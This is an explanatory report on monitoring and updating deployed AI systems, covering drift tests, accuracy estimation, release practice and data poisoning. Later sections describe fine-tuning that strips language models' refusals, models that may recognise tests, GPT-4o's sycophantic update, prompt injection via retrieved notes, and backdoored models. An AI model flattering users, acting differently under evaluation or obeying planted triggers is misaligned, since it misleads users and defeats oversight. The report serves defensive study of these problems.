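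Rabanser and colleagues measured this dependence on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They altered the images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating them or removing some images of one class, and compared samples of 10 to 10,000 altered images with unaltered ones. The best method ran a KS test on each of the classifier's output scores. It detected the change in 19 per cent of trials with 10 images, 47 per cent with 100, 70 per cent with 1,000 and 79 per cent with 10,000. The best version of MMD detected it in 43 per cent of trials with 100 images and 61 per cent with 1,000, but needed too much computing to test on larger samples. These images are far simpler than a hospital's records, so the exact rates won't carry over, but the results suggest that a test needing less computing can work at least as well as a more demanding one.

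A longer window collects more cases but dilutes a recent change. If a hospital installs a new scanner three days before the end of a 30-day window, only about a tenth of the images come from it. With 100 images, Rabanser and colleagues detected 64 per cent of changes that affected every image, but only 25 per cent of those that affected one image in ten. One remedy is to run a short window for sudden changes alongside a long one for slow ones, though this requires more tests.

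More tests mean more false alarms. If a utility tests 100 input variables at the 5 per cent level and nothing has changed, it should expect five false alarms. If the variables are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or over 99 per cent. Repeating the tests every week would produce about 260 false alarms a year.

The Bonferroni correction, which Rabanser and colleagues used, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 per cent. The chance of any false alarm in a round then falls to 5 per cent or less. But with 200 cases per window, the gap needed for an alarm rises from 14 to 20 percentage points, so real drift is easier to miss. It is often better to test fewer variables, chosen because the model depends on them.

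Kore and colleagues found that sample size seriously limited drift detection in a real hospital system. They replaced part of a sample of chest X-rays with images of men only. With 500 images in each sample, their MMD test never came close to raising an alarm, even when they had replaced half. With 4,000 images, it raised an alarm when they had replaced 40 per cent. A large provider takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

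The amount of change needed to trigger an alarm also depended on the kind of patient. Replacing 5 per cent of the images with those of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough, compared with 30 per cent for patients over 65. Young patients made up only 6 per cent of the hospital's patients and older ones 62 per cent, which may explain some of the difference, but Kore and colleagues found the opposite pattern for inpatients and outpatients and could not explain it. An operator can run the same experiment on its own past data to learn which changes its monitor would miss.

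### Drift without harm, and harm without visible drift

Input drift does no harm if the model handles the new cases well. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and ran it on photographs taken from the other. Their drift tests detected the change easily, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new photographs.

Kore and colleagues used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment in detecting drift. They had 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, and a model for identifying 14 findings. They repeatedly compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the periods. A maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the first wave, though with a delay. The model's AUROC, averaged over all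 the findings, hardly changed.

Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as accuracy. This seems a better reading of the results than that the alarm was of little use because the model still did its job. The labels came from a program written before the pandemic, with no category for COVID-19. The stable AUROC therefore shows that the model still recognised the old findings, but not whether a model built before the pandemic was adequate for a ward full of COVID-19 patients. Averages can also hide a decline. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3 per cent, but those for some individual findings moved more.

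Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of an alarm without harm in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. A chest X-ray model converts each image into 1,024 internal numbers, from which its final layer computes the answers. They altered those numbers only in directions that do not affect the answers. An MMD test on a condensed version of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the outputs raised none. The alarms were correct because the data had changed, but no prediction was worse.

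They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and ran two models on each. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97 per cent of these tests and the output monitor in 52 per cent. In 22 of the 60 combinations of alteration and model, the predicted probabilities matched the real frequencies better than before. The output monitor was the better guide to errors in the predicted probabilities, but no single signal was best for every kind of harm.

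All the alterations were artificial, and both models fell short of the minimum AUROC of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had set beforehand, scoring 0.73 and 0.71. Two better models gave similar results in a follow-up, which also tested shifting the outputs directly to make the probabilities less accurate. The output monitor detected the larger of these shifts, while the internal monitor detected none. This suggests running both monitors, and checking the scanner after an internal alarm before retraining the model.

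The opposite failure, missing a harmful change, is worse. If interest rates rise, applicants with the same incomes and debts as last year's may default more often. This is concept drift, a change in P(y | x). The applications look the same and the model gives them the same scores, so no test that uses only inputs and scores can detect the change, however large the sample. The bank has to wait for missed payments or use information from outside the model, such as news of the rate rise.

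Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tried to build an alarm that sounds only for harmful changes. They train the model's last layer to represent a range of plausible settings. On familiar cases, models drawn from that range mostly agree, but on unfamiliar ones they diverge. The monitor draws K alternative models and finds the one that disagrees most often with the main model on m recent cases:

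φ = max over k of (1/m) × (number of cases where alternative k disagrees with the main model)

It raises an alarm if φ is higher than in, say, 90 per cent of samples from the reference data.

With 50 cases from each new setting, the monitor detected 99 per cent of harmful changes in tissue slides from different hospitals and 69 per cent in heart disease records. The heart disease result is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs, and an older method that needs access to the training data reached 82 per cent. The researchers also trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, and tested it on each half-year afterwards. Its accuracy hardly fell, and the monitor rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older ones, accuracy fell clearly and the monitor detected the change.

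A hospital wants that combination in an alarm. But the method still computes disagreement from the inputs alone, so it cannot detect pure concept drift. Nguyen and colleagues' guarantees hold only under assumptions about how the data changed, and an operator without ground truth can't check those assumptions.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods go further and estimate how accurate the model is now. One is importance weighting, which reuses labelled cases from the reference period and gives more weight to the kinds that have become common. Take the bank's income groups again, and suppose the model used to be wrong about 2 per cent of high-income applicants, 5 per cent of middle-income ones and 10 per cent of low-income ones. With the old shares, its error rate was 4.5 per cent. With the new shares it is

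0.3 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 6.1%

The bank gets this figure before any new loan is repaid. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume P(y | x) has stayed the same. If a recession doubles the error rate in every group, the true figure rises to 12.2 per cent but the estimate stays at 6.1 per cent.

Another method relies on the model's own probabilities. It requires them to be calibrated, meaning that of all the patients given a 30 per cent risk, about 30 per cent deteriorate. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) sets out the formulas, which apply as well to patients as to stars. If p is a case's probability and t the alert threshold, then

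estimated correct alarms = Σ p over cases with p ≥ t

estimated false alarms = Σ (1 − p) over cases with p ≥ t

estimated missed cases = Σ p over cases with p < t

In the earlier example, the hospital alert flagged 170 of 1,000 patients. If their average predicted probability of deteriorating is 47 per cent and the other 830 average 2.4 per cent, the formulas reproduce the alert's 80 correct alarms, 90 false alarms and 20 missed patients. Now suppose a new virus produces the same readings but is milder, so only 24 per cent of the flagged patients deteriorate. The hospital's estimate stays at 47 per cent because the readings have not changed.

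Calibration is often poor to begin with. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, more so for common classes than for rare ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) corrects confidence separately for each class. One version divides the model's raw outputs by a number T before converting them to probabilities, choosing T for each class so that average confidence matches measured accuracy on labelled reference cases.

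They tested this on 197 changes in the data. The table gives the average error of the estimates, in percentage points, across several calibration methods.

| Estimated measure | One correction for all classes | Separate correction for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| AUROC | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Sensitivity | 20.4 | 15.0 |
| Positive predictive value | 31.2 | 27.0 |

The best single method reduced the error in estimating accuracy to 2.9 points. But accuracy is the least useful of these measures when the condition is rare, because if 2 per cent of machines fail, a model that never predicts a failure is 98 per cent accurate. An error of 27 points in the positive predictive value is too large for a hospital deciding whether nurses should keep answering an alert.

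Most of the evidence also comes from conditions unlike those in a hospital. Only seven of the 197 changes came from real medical data, which were images of skin lesions from other institutions. The rest were artificial corruptions of everyday pictures. An operator can still use these estimates to decide where to pay for labels first. When the true outcomes arrive, the operator should compare them with the earlier estimates to learn how far to trust the next ones.

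### Checking language models

Language models need different checks because free text doesn't sort neatly into categories and a question may have several acceptable answers. An operator can run MMD on numerical representations of users' questions, but an alarm may mean only that people are asking about something new. The usual alternatives are to rerun a fixed test, have people review a sample of answers, or have another model grade them. The open questions listed by Rao and colleagues include how often to monitor and how to balance automated checks with human-validated ones.

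Suppose a railway has an assistant that answers technicians' questions from its maintenance manuals. Every week the railway asks it the same 200 questions and compares the answers with agreed ones. Because the questions stay the same, a lasting change in the score must come from the system or the marking. The supplier may have replaced the model, for example, or somebody may have broken the search through the manuals. A drift test on inputs cannot detect either change.

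Small changes in the score are hard to interpret. If the assistant got 180 answers right last week and 174 this week, it may have got ten questions wrong that it previously got right, and four right that it previously got wrong. With 14 changed answers, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18 per cent of the time. Asking each question several times helps the railway estimate how much the score normally varies.

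A fixed test also becomes outdated. When the railway buys a new type of train, technicians start asking about it, but the test still covers only the old ones. The score may also stay misleadingly high if the questions have leaked into a newer model's training data or the model detects that it is being tested.

Human reviewers check answers to questions technicians really ask, but a small sample can miss rare errors. If 1 per cent of answers contain a serious error, a reviewer who reads 300 random answers still has a 5 per cent chance of finding none. Reviewers also get tired, disagree with each other and accept wrong answers that sound right. The railway can measure how often they miss errors by adding answers with known errors to the sample and counting how many the reviewers catch.

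Fixed quotas cause a further error, which Kore and colleagues illustrate with male and female patients. Suppose the assistant is right about electric trains 92 per cent of the time and about diesel trains 80 per cent of the time. Reviewers who always read 90 electric answers and 10 diesel ones will find it about 91 per cent accurate. If the technicians' questions shift to 90 per cent diesel, its true accuracy falls to about 81 per cent, but the reviewers will still report 91 unless someone notices the shift and changes the quotas.

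A model can grade every answer, but it makes errors of its own. Model graders tend to favour longer answers, answers written by similar models, and the first answer in a pair. If the grader and the assistant come from the same supplier, they may also make the same factual errors.

Even a fairly good grader gives a misleading total when errors are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of the assistant's answers are wrong, and the grader flags 80 per cent of the wrong answers and 5 per cent of the right ones. It flags 6.5 per cent of all answers, most of them wrongly, just as most of the hospital's alarms were false when the condition was rare. If people have labelled enough answers to establish the grader's sensitivity se and specificity sp, the railway can recover the true error rate from the flagged share r:

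error rate = (r + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1) = (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 2%

The correction fails if the grader changes. If an update makes the grader flag 8 per cent of right answers, the flagged share rises from 6.5 to 9.4 per cent, and the railway may start looking for a fault in an assistant that is no worse than before. The railway can prevent this by keeping the grader on a fixed version and rerunning it on the labelled answers whenever the version has to change.

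## How model updates introduce faults and how they are released safely

An operator that finds harmful drift will usually want to retrain or replace the model. But any change to an AI system can cause a regression, which is a fault in something that worked before, and many of these changes don't look like a new model.

Several kinds of change can make the railway's maintenance assistant give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. Its supplier may retrain the model, which alters its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The other changes leave the model itself unchanged. Someone at the railway may reword the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software puts in front of every question. A safeguard that blocks questions about disabling alarms may become stricter and also block questions about testing them. The search tool may return five passages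 from the manuals instead of ten, or the parts database may switch from millimetres to inches.

If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can replace it without the railway installing anything. If the new model then gave worse answers, the railway's own change records would not show that the model had been replaced.

### Counting the new errors

A rise in accuracy is the balance of errors repaired and errors introduced. Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. A case that the new model repairs is a positive flip. Over N test cases, the negative flip rate is

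NFR = (1/N) × (number of cases where the old model was right and the new one is wrong)

Suppose a hospital tests two versions of its alert on the same 1,000 patients, and accuracy rises from 90 to 93 per cent.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The negative flip rate is 30/1,000, or 3 per cent. The positive flip rate is 6 per cent, and the difference is the 3-point gain in accuracy. Accuracy would also rise from 90 to 93 per cent with 30 repairs and no new errors, or with 100 repairs and 70 new errors, so a hospital can't work out the number of new errors from the gain alone. If the two versions made their errors independently, there would be 63 negative flips. To count the actual negative flips, the hospital has to compare the versions patient by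 patient or ask the supplier to do so.

The rate counts all errors equally. If the 60 repaired errors were false alarms and the 30 new ones are missed patients, the hospital may well be better off with the old version.

Nurses also learn where an alert tends to be wrong. Suppose 80 of the old version's 100 errors concerned patients on dialysis, whose creatinine is usually high, and nurses had learned to assess those patients themselves. Only the other 20 errors affected care. The new version fixes 60 of the dialysis errors but makes 30 new ones in patients recovering from surgery, for whom the nurses trust the alert. If they catch none of the new errors, 50 errors now affect care, even though the total has fallen from 100 to 70. The nurses will probably learn the new pattern eventually, and sooner if the hospital tells them which patients the two versions score differently.

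An update can also make a model easier to attack. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) introduces the term "robustness negative flips" for cases where the old model withstood an attack but the new one does not. For example, a bank's old fraud detector might block a stolen-card payment however the thief adjusts the amount, while the new one blocks it at $500 but allows it at $480. Both versions would pass a test that contains only the $500 payment.

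### Safeguards lost through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. A bank might fine-tune a general language model on past conversations between its staff and customers. The supplier will have trained the original model to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with emptying someone else's account. The bank's examples probably contain few such requests, so the new training does little to preserve the refusals.

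In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how fine-tuning affects refusals in Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten deliberately harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction.

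Harmless data did less damage, but still a considerable amount. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned with one pass through Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions, its answers to 31.8 per cent of the harmful instructions received the worst grade. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into the same data, the figure fell to 21.8 per cent. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1 per cent, and the model was still less safe than before fine-tuning.

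The problem has persisted in newer models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on harmless data and tested them with 440 unsafe requests. The models complied with substantially more of the requests in every case. Training one model on its own answers to the same questions did far less damage, so the unfamiliar content seems to matter more than the training procedure.

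They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, one run's model complied with 73 per cent of the unsafe requests and another's with 82 per cent. A bank that trains and tests a model only once could easily mistake a chance result for evidence of a safer training method.

The evidence on medical models is mixed. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test using conversations in Japanese, medical fine-tuning lowered one model's safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 and a larger model's from 6.40 to 4.85. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested language models controlling a simulated hospital robot with 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. It compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose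 counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence than a finding of harm, but the open models in the study violated medical ethics in a median of 72.8 per cent of trials, so many had little room to become less safe.

The losses may occur because safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, a finding that *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites from earlier research. If fine-tuning makes a model more likely to begin with "Certainly", the rest of a harmful answer may follow. Whatever the cause, a bank cannot rely on the supplier's safety results for its fine-tuned version. It has to repeat the tests several times and add harmful requests specific to banking.

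### Hosted models that change without notice

A hosted model can change even if the operator never fine-tunes it. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's hosted models. In the paper's first edition, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and many readers took this as proof that the model had become less capable.

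Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected that every number in the test was prime. The March version called almost every number prime and the June version almost none, so neither could tell primes from other numbers. They also criticised the programming test. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, and Chen and colleagues counted the result as code that would not run, without checking whether the code itself was correct.

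The criticism seems right about ability, but an operator also has reason to worry about behaviour. If a utility's software passes a language model's answers straight to a scheduling program, a few added formatting marks could make the program reject every answer, even if the model is as capable as before.

Comparing two dated versions also misses any changes between them. *ChatLog* (2023) therefore put the same questions to ChatGPT every month, and some every day. The railway's weekly test of its assistant can reveal such changes in the same way. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed, dated version, known as pinning, but they eventually retire old versions and the operator then has to move to a newer one.

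Suppliers can miss serious faults in their own updates. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the fault to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One of them was a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

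OpenAI's tests on fixed questions had generally looked good, as had an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small share of users who received the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the trial users liked the update. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, and the problem was clear by Sunday. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

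A hospital chatbot with the same fault might agree with a patient who wants to believe that chest pain is only indigestion, and the patient would probably rate it well. User approval is therefore a poor test for sycophancy, and a hospital would need clinicians to judge whether the answers are right.

### A trading failure and a school-bus recall

Bad releases were costly long before language models. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty release of ordinary trading software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reconstructs the events.

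Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. To join a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight wrote code that reused an old software switch. That switch had once turned on a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was complete, but did not retest the function.

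In July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. When the programme opened on 1 August, orders reaching that server activated the old function, which kept sending trades because it received no signal to stop. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Its staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven updated servers, which made those servers run the old function as well.

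Knight had installed the code in stages over several days, but the orders that used the switch arrived only when the programme opened, so the earlier stages could hardly have exposed the fault. A second technician could have found the missing code by checking the servers, but Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

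Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, issued a recall over a subtler fault. In autumn 2025, some of its cars stopped for school buses but drove on too early. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended.

Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that an update caused this fault (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Its cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A 20 August release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software then sometimes calculated that a stopped Waymo car was blocking the school bus, and the car moved off. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the predictions changed, so engineers who tested either part alone could have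 missed the fault.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. Waymo recorded the first known incident on 22 September, found the cause in October and installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

The update doesn't explain every school-bus incident. On 12 January 2026, after the fix, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. This is from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

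The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, since most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it was complete. Waymo answered that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. There is good evidence that the August update was a cause of the incidents in autumn 2025, but the later ones may have several causes.

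### Releasing an update step by step

A bank that wants to replace its fraud detector can limit the harm from a faulty version by exposing customers to it gradually. It first runs regression tests, comparing the old and new versions on the same past payments. The tests should include payments that earlier versions got wrong, known attacks with small variations, and enough cases from each important customer group. The bank sets an error limit for each group, so that it can detect worse results for rural customers even if results for city customers improve. Fraud specialists then individually examine the negative flips, which are payments that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong.

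These tests should cover the whole system, including data feeds and the software that acts on the scores. For industrial plants, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise testing first on infrastructure built for that purpose, then on more realistic equipment that is not in service, and only then in production. Even a thorough test on past cases can miss a fault that an attacker planted by poisoning the retraining data, if only a particular input triggers it.

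The next step is parallel running, in which the new version scores live payments while the old one still makes every decision. This can reveal a broken data feed or slow responses without affecting customers. It also reduces the amount of labelling needed. When both versions block or both pass a payment, they are either both right or both wrong, so investigators can learn which version is more accurate by checking only the disagreements. In the hospital example, that would mean checking 90 patients out of 1,000 (60 repaired errors plus 30 new ones).

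But parallel running cannot show how people respond to the new version's decisions. If the new version would have blocked a customer's payment, the customer does not complain, because the old version let the payment through. Similarly, if an automated vehicle's new software would have braked and the old software did not, everything the sensors record afterwards follows from the old software's decision.

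The bank therefore moves on to a limited release, in which the new version decides for perhaps 1 per cent of customers. It should choose them at random, because volunteers or employees may spend differently from other customers. The trial has to last long enough for customers to notice fraud and report it, which may take weeks.

The size of a trial determines which faults it is likely to reveal. If a fault affects one payment in 10,000, the bank needs about 30,000 payments for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and proportionally more for rarer faults. When NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that mileage, the 12 citations correspond to roughly one per million miles. A trial on 1 per cent of the fleet would cover 20,000 miles a week, so it would need nearly three years for a 95 per cent chance of at least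 one citation.

The fault probably occurred more often than police cited it, since they don't see every violation. Still, simulating many encounters with school buses before release is a much better way to find it than waiting for a small trial fleet to encounter them, and a trial during the school holidays might not encounter any.

Before the limited release begins, the bank needs a stopping rule that states which result ends the trial and who has the authority to end it. Suppose the old version wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of honest payments. At that rate, the bank can expect about 100 wrong blocks in 20,000 honest payments, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the bank ends the trial when wrong blocks exceed 130, it will rarely stop a version that is no worse than the old one and will almost certainly stop one that doubles the rate. But it will have only about a one in six chance of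 catching a version that raises the rate to 0.6 per cent. To detect such a small rise more reliably, the bank needs either more payments in the trial or a lower limit, which would also stop more versions that are no worse than the old one.

Some faults should stop a release after a single case, such as an automated vehicle driving past a school bus while children are crossing. The rule for stopping a release also has to give weight to warnings that are hard to measure. OpenAI released an update despite its testers' doubts because users had rated it well. The company has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural concerns even when its measurements look good. Knight Capital lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its staff tried to repair the software while it was still trading.

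A supplier that writes and applies its own rule for when to stop may decide differently from the people exposed to the risk. For example, Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but the company refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

An operator that finds a fault has options between running the system unchanged and shutting it down. When Waymo recalled its software in 2026 because cars might drive into standing water, it restricted operations in bad weather and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA. That June, it also changed the scope of its service after finding that cars might enter closed motorway construction zones (NHTSA, 2026).

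If the limited release goes well, the bank extends the new version to more customers in stages and keeps the old one ready. Someone other than the installer should confirm that every server has the right version, a check that Knight did not have. The bank should also record which version made each decision. Otherwise, if complaints rise a month later, investigators may not be able to tell whether the rise began with the update.

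### Rules for approving changes

Medical device regulation used to be poorly suited to models that need retraining. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and a manufacturer generally needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrained its model every year might have had to apply for a new review each time.

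In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, which set out future changes to a device when it is first reviewed. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, published in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. A supplier of a sepsis alert regulated as a device might fill them in as follows.

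| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain once a year on recent patients, with the same inputs and purpose |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with limits for acceptance | Release only if sensitivity and PPV are no worse than before, overall and for patients over 69 |
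| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | Fewer missed patients, weighed against the risk of learning from records that the alert has altered |

If the retrained model misses one of its limits, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. Extending the alert to children would need a new application because the plan covers only adults. The impact assessment should also consider the changes in combination. This might have helped catch a fault like the one in GPT-4o, where each change had looked good separately.

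The main weakness is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee and makes itself. If a hospital switches the units of its creatinine results, the alert can fail even though the manufacturer has followed the plan. A protocol with loose limits would also let the manufacturer release a poor update with the FDA's prior approval, so the plan's value depends on how strictly the FDA examines those limits.

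Vehicle regulators in many countries focus on the manufacturer's process. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, requires a manufacturer to have documented procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates, known as a software update management system. An approval authority audits the system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must determine whether the update affects any feature covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer may need to get the approval extended first.

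The regulation also requires the vehicle to protect updates against tampering. If a wireless update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must inform the user about the update and prevent installation during driving if that would be unsafe.

The United States does not apply UN Regulation 156, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, so the regulation did not govern Waymo's August release. It might not have prevented the fault even if it had applied, because a manufacturer can authenticate, document and correctly install an update that makes worse predictions about school buses. Finding that kind of fault requires tests that include school buses.

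### Whether to freeze a model or keep updating it

Many plant engineers prefer to leave a working system alone, with good reason. A power station may run for a year or more between planned outages, and installing a patch can mean restarting a controller that keeps a boiler within safe limits. The equipment supplier often has to confirm first that the patch works with its control software. Engineers may have to repeat the safety tests on systems that protect people from injury, and some controllers are so old that nobody makes patches for them. Patches that an office installs within days can therefore take months or years to reach OT.

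Freezing an AI model has similar benefits. The test results still apply to the version in use, and staff know its usual errors. But freezing does not stop drift, and it gives attackers more time to exploit a known weakness. An operator may also miss improvements, as did the organisations that kept the first version of Epic's sepsis model long after a better one was available.

Small changes are easier to test and undo, but more frequent updates create more chances to release a fault. Suppose 2 per cent of updates contain a serious fault that testing misses. A bank that updates once a year has a 2 per cent chance of releasing one that year. With weekly updates, the chance rises to 1 − 0.98^52, or about 65 per cent. To keep the yearly risk at 2 per cent, the bank would have to reduce the risk per update to about 0.04 per cent. A bank that updates weekly can probably repair a fault sooner, though,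 so it might accept more faults if each does less harm.

CISA and ASD's ACSC favor regular updates combined with validation. They also want suppliers who find signs that an AI product can give improper advice to tell operators, and they want operators to be able to disable AI features. An operator of a hosted model could also seek the right to stay on a pinned version, with enough notice of its retirement to test the replacement.

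An operator can update different parts of an AI system on different schedules. A utility can install security patches on the server that runs its load forecast while keeping the model's weights unchanged. It should still rerun the regression tests, because even a new version of a calculation library can alter results slightly. Retraining the model every month is reasonable, since the utility will know within a day if the new version's forecasts are worse.

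A model that adjusts a boiler's controls justifies more caution, so engineers might replace it only during planned outages. If someone discovers a serious vulnerability between outages, the engineers can disconnect the affected computer from other networks until they can install the patch, or turn off the AI feature and return to conventional control.

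## Attacks through training data and suppliers' components

Updates bring new data and software into an AI system, and the operator usually hasn't made all of it. A bank that retrains its fraud detector uses records that customers and shops helped to create, and it runs the detector on software written by outside programmers. Someone who can alter those records or that software may be able to change the detector without breaking into the bank's computers.

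| Material | Example | Who outside the operator could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| New records | Payments and fraud reports that a bank uses for retraining | Customers, shops, or anyone who controls their accounts |
| User feedback | Technicians' ratings of a railway assistant's answers | Anyone with a stolen login |
| Fine-tuning examples | Sample conversations that a bank buys from a contractor | The contractor's staff, or an intruder in its systems |
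| Downloaded model | An open model that a hospital adapts | Its maker, someone who takes over the maker's account, or authors of web pages in its training data |
| Software package | A library that connects an assistant to a model | The people who maintain it, or someone with their passwords |

Insiders can alter data too. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, point out that radiology technicians, pathology staff and people who maintain patient records can add data as part of their normal jobs. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plant operators to know where their training data is and to control who, including suppliers with remote access, can view or change it.

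An attacker can hide instructions in text that a model reads only while answering a question, such as a clinical note that an assistant looks up. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes this attack, called prompt injection, as often more pressing than poisoning for assistants that retrieve documents. Deleting the note removes the instructions, but a model that has already learned from a poisoned training record is not repaired by deleting the record.

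### What poisoning can do to a model

According to *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025), attackers most often want either to make a model perform worse overall or to control what it does with certain inputs. For the second aim, they can cause targeted errors in a recognisable group of cases or plant a hidden trigger (a backdoor) that makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a particular signal.

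Suppose a bank's fraud detector catches 80 per cent of fraudulent payments. If false reports make it less accurate across all payments, the rate might fall to 70 per cent, and the bank will notice once investigators confirm the missed cases. A targeted error is harder to notice. If criminals train the detector to treat payments to one online shop as legitimate, and that shop receives one in 1,000 fraudulent payments, the overall rate falls only to 79.9 per cent even if the detector misses them all. If the detector has a hidden trigger, the rate stays at 80 per cent until somebody uses it.

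### Slow tampering that looks like drift

A bank might retrain its fraud detector every month and block a new version only if it catches at least 2 percentage points less fraud than the previous one. If tampering lowers the catch rate for one kind of fraud by 1.5 points a month, every version passes the check, and the rate falls by 18 points in a year. If the bank instead compared each version with the original, it would block the second month's version, which is 3 points worse. The same decline can also happen without tampering, because criminals change their methods, so the bank would still have to find the cause.

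Automatic retraining can spread the damage. When the detector misses a fraudulent payment and nobody reports it, the bank records it as legitimate. The next version of the detector then trains on the wrong label, even if the attacker has stopped. Any other model the bank trains on those records, such as one that sets credit limits, may learn the same mistake.

Researchers have studied poisoning disguised as drift for years. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) argues that false data injected during a genuine change can slow a model's adaptation or send it in the wrong direction. The false data can also waste experts' time. If a hospital can label only 200 cases a month, some of those 200 may be planted.

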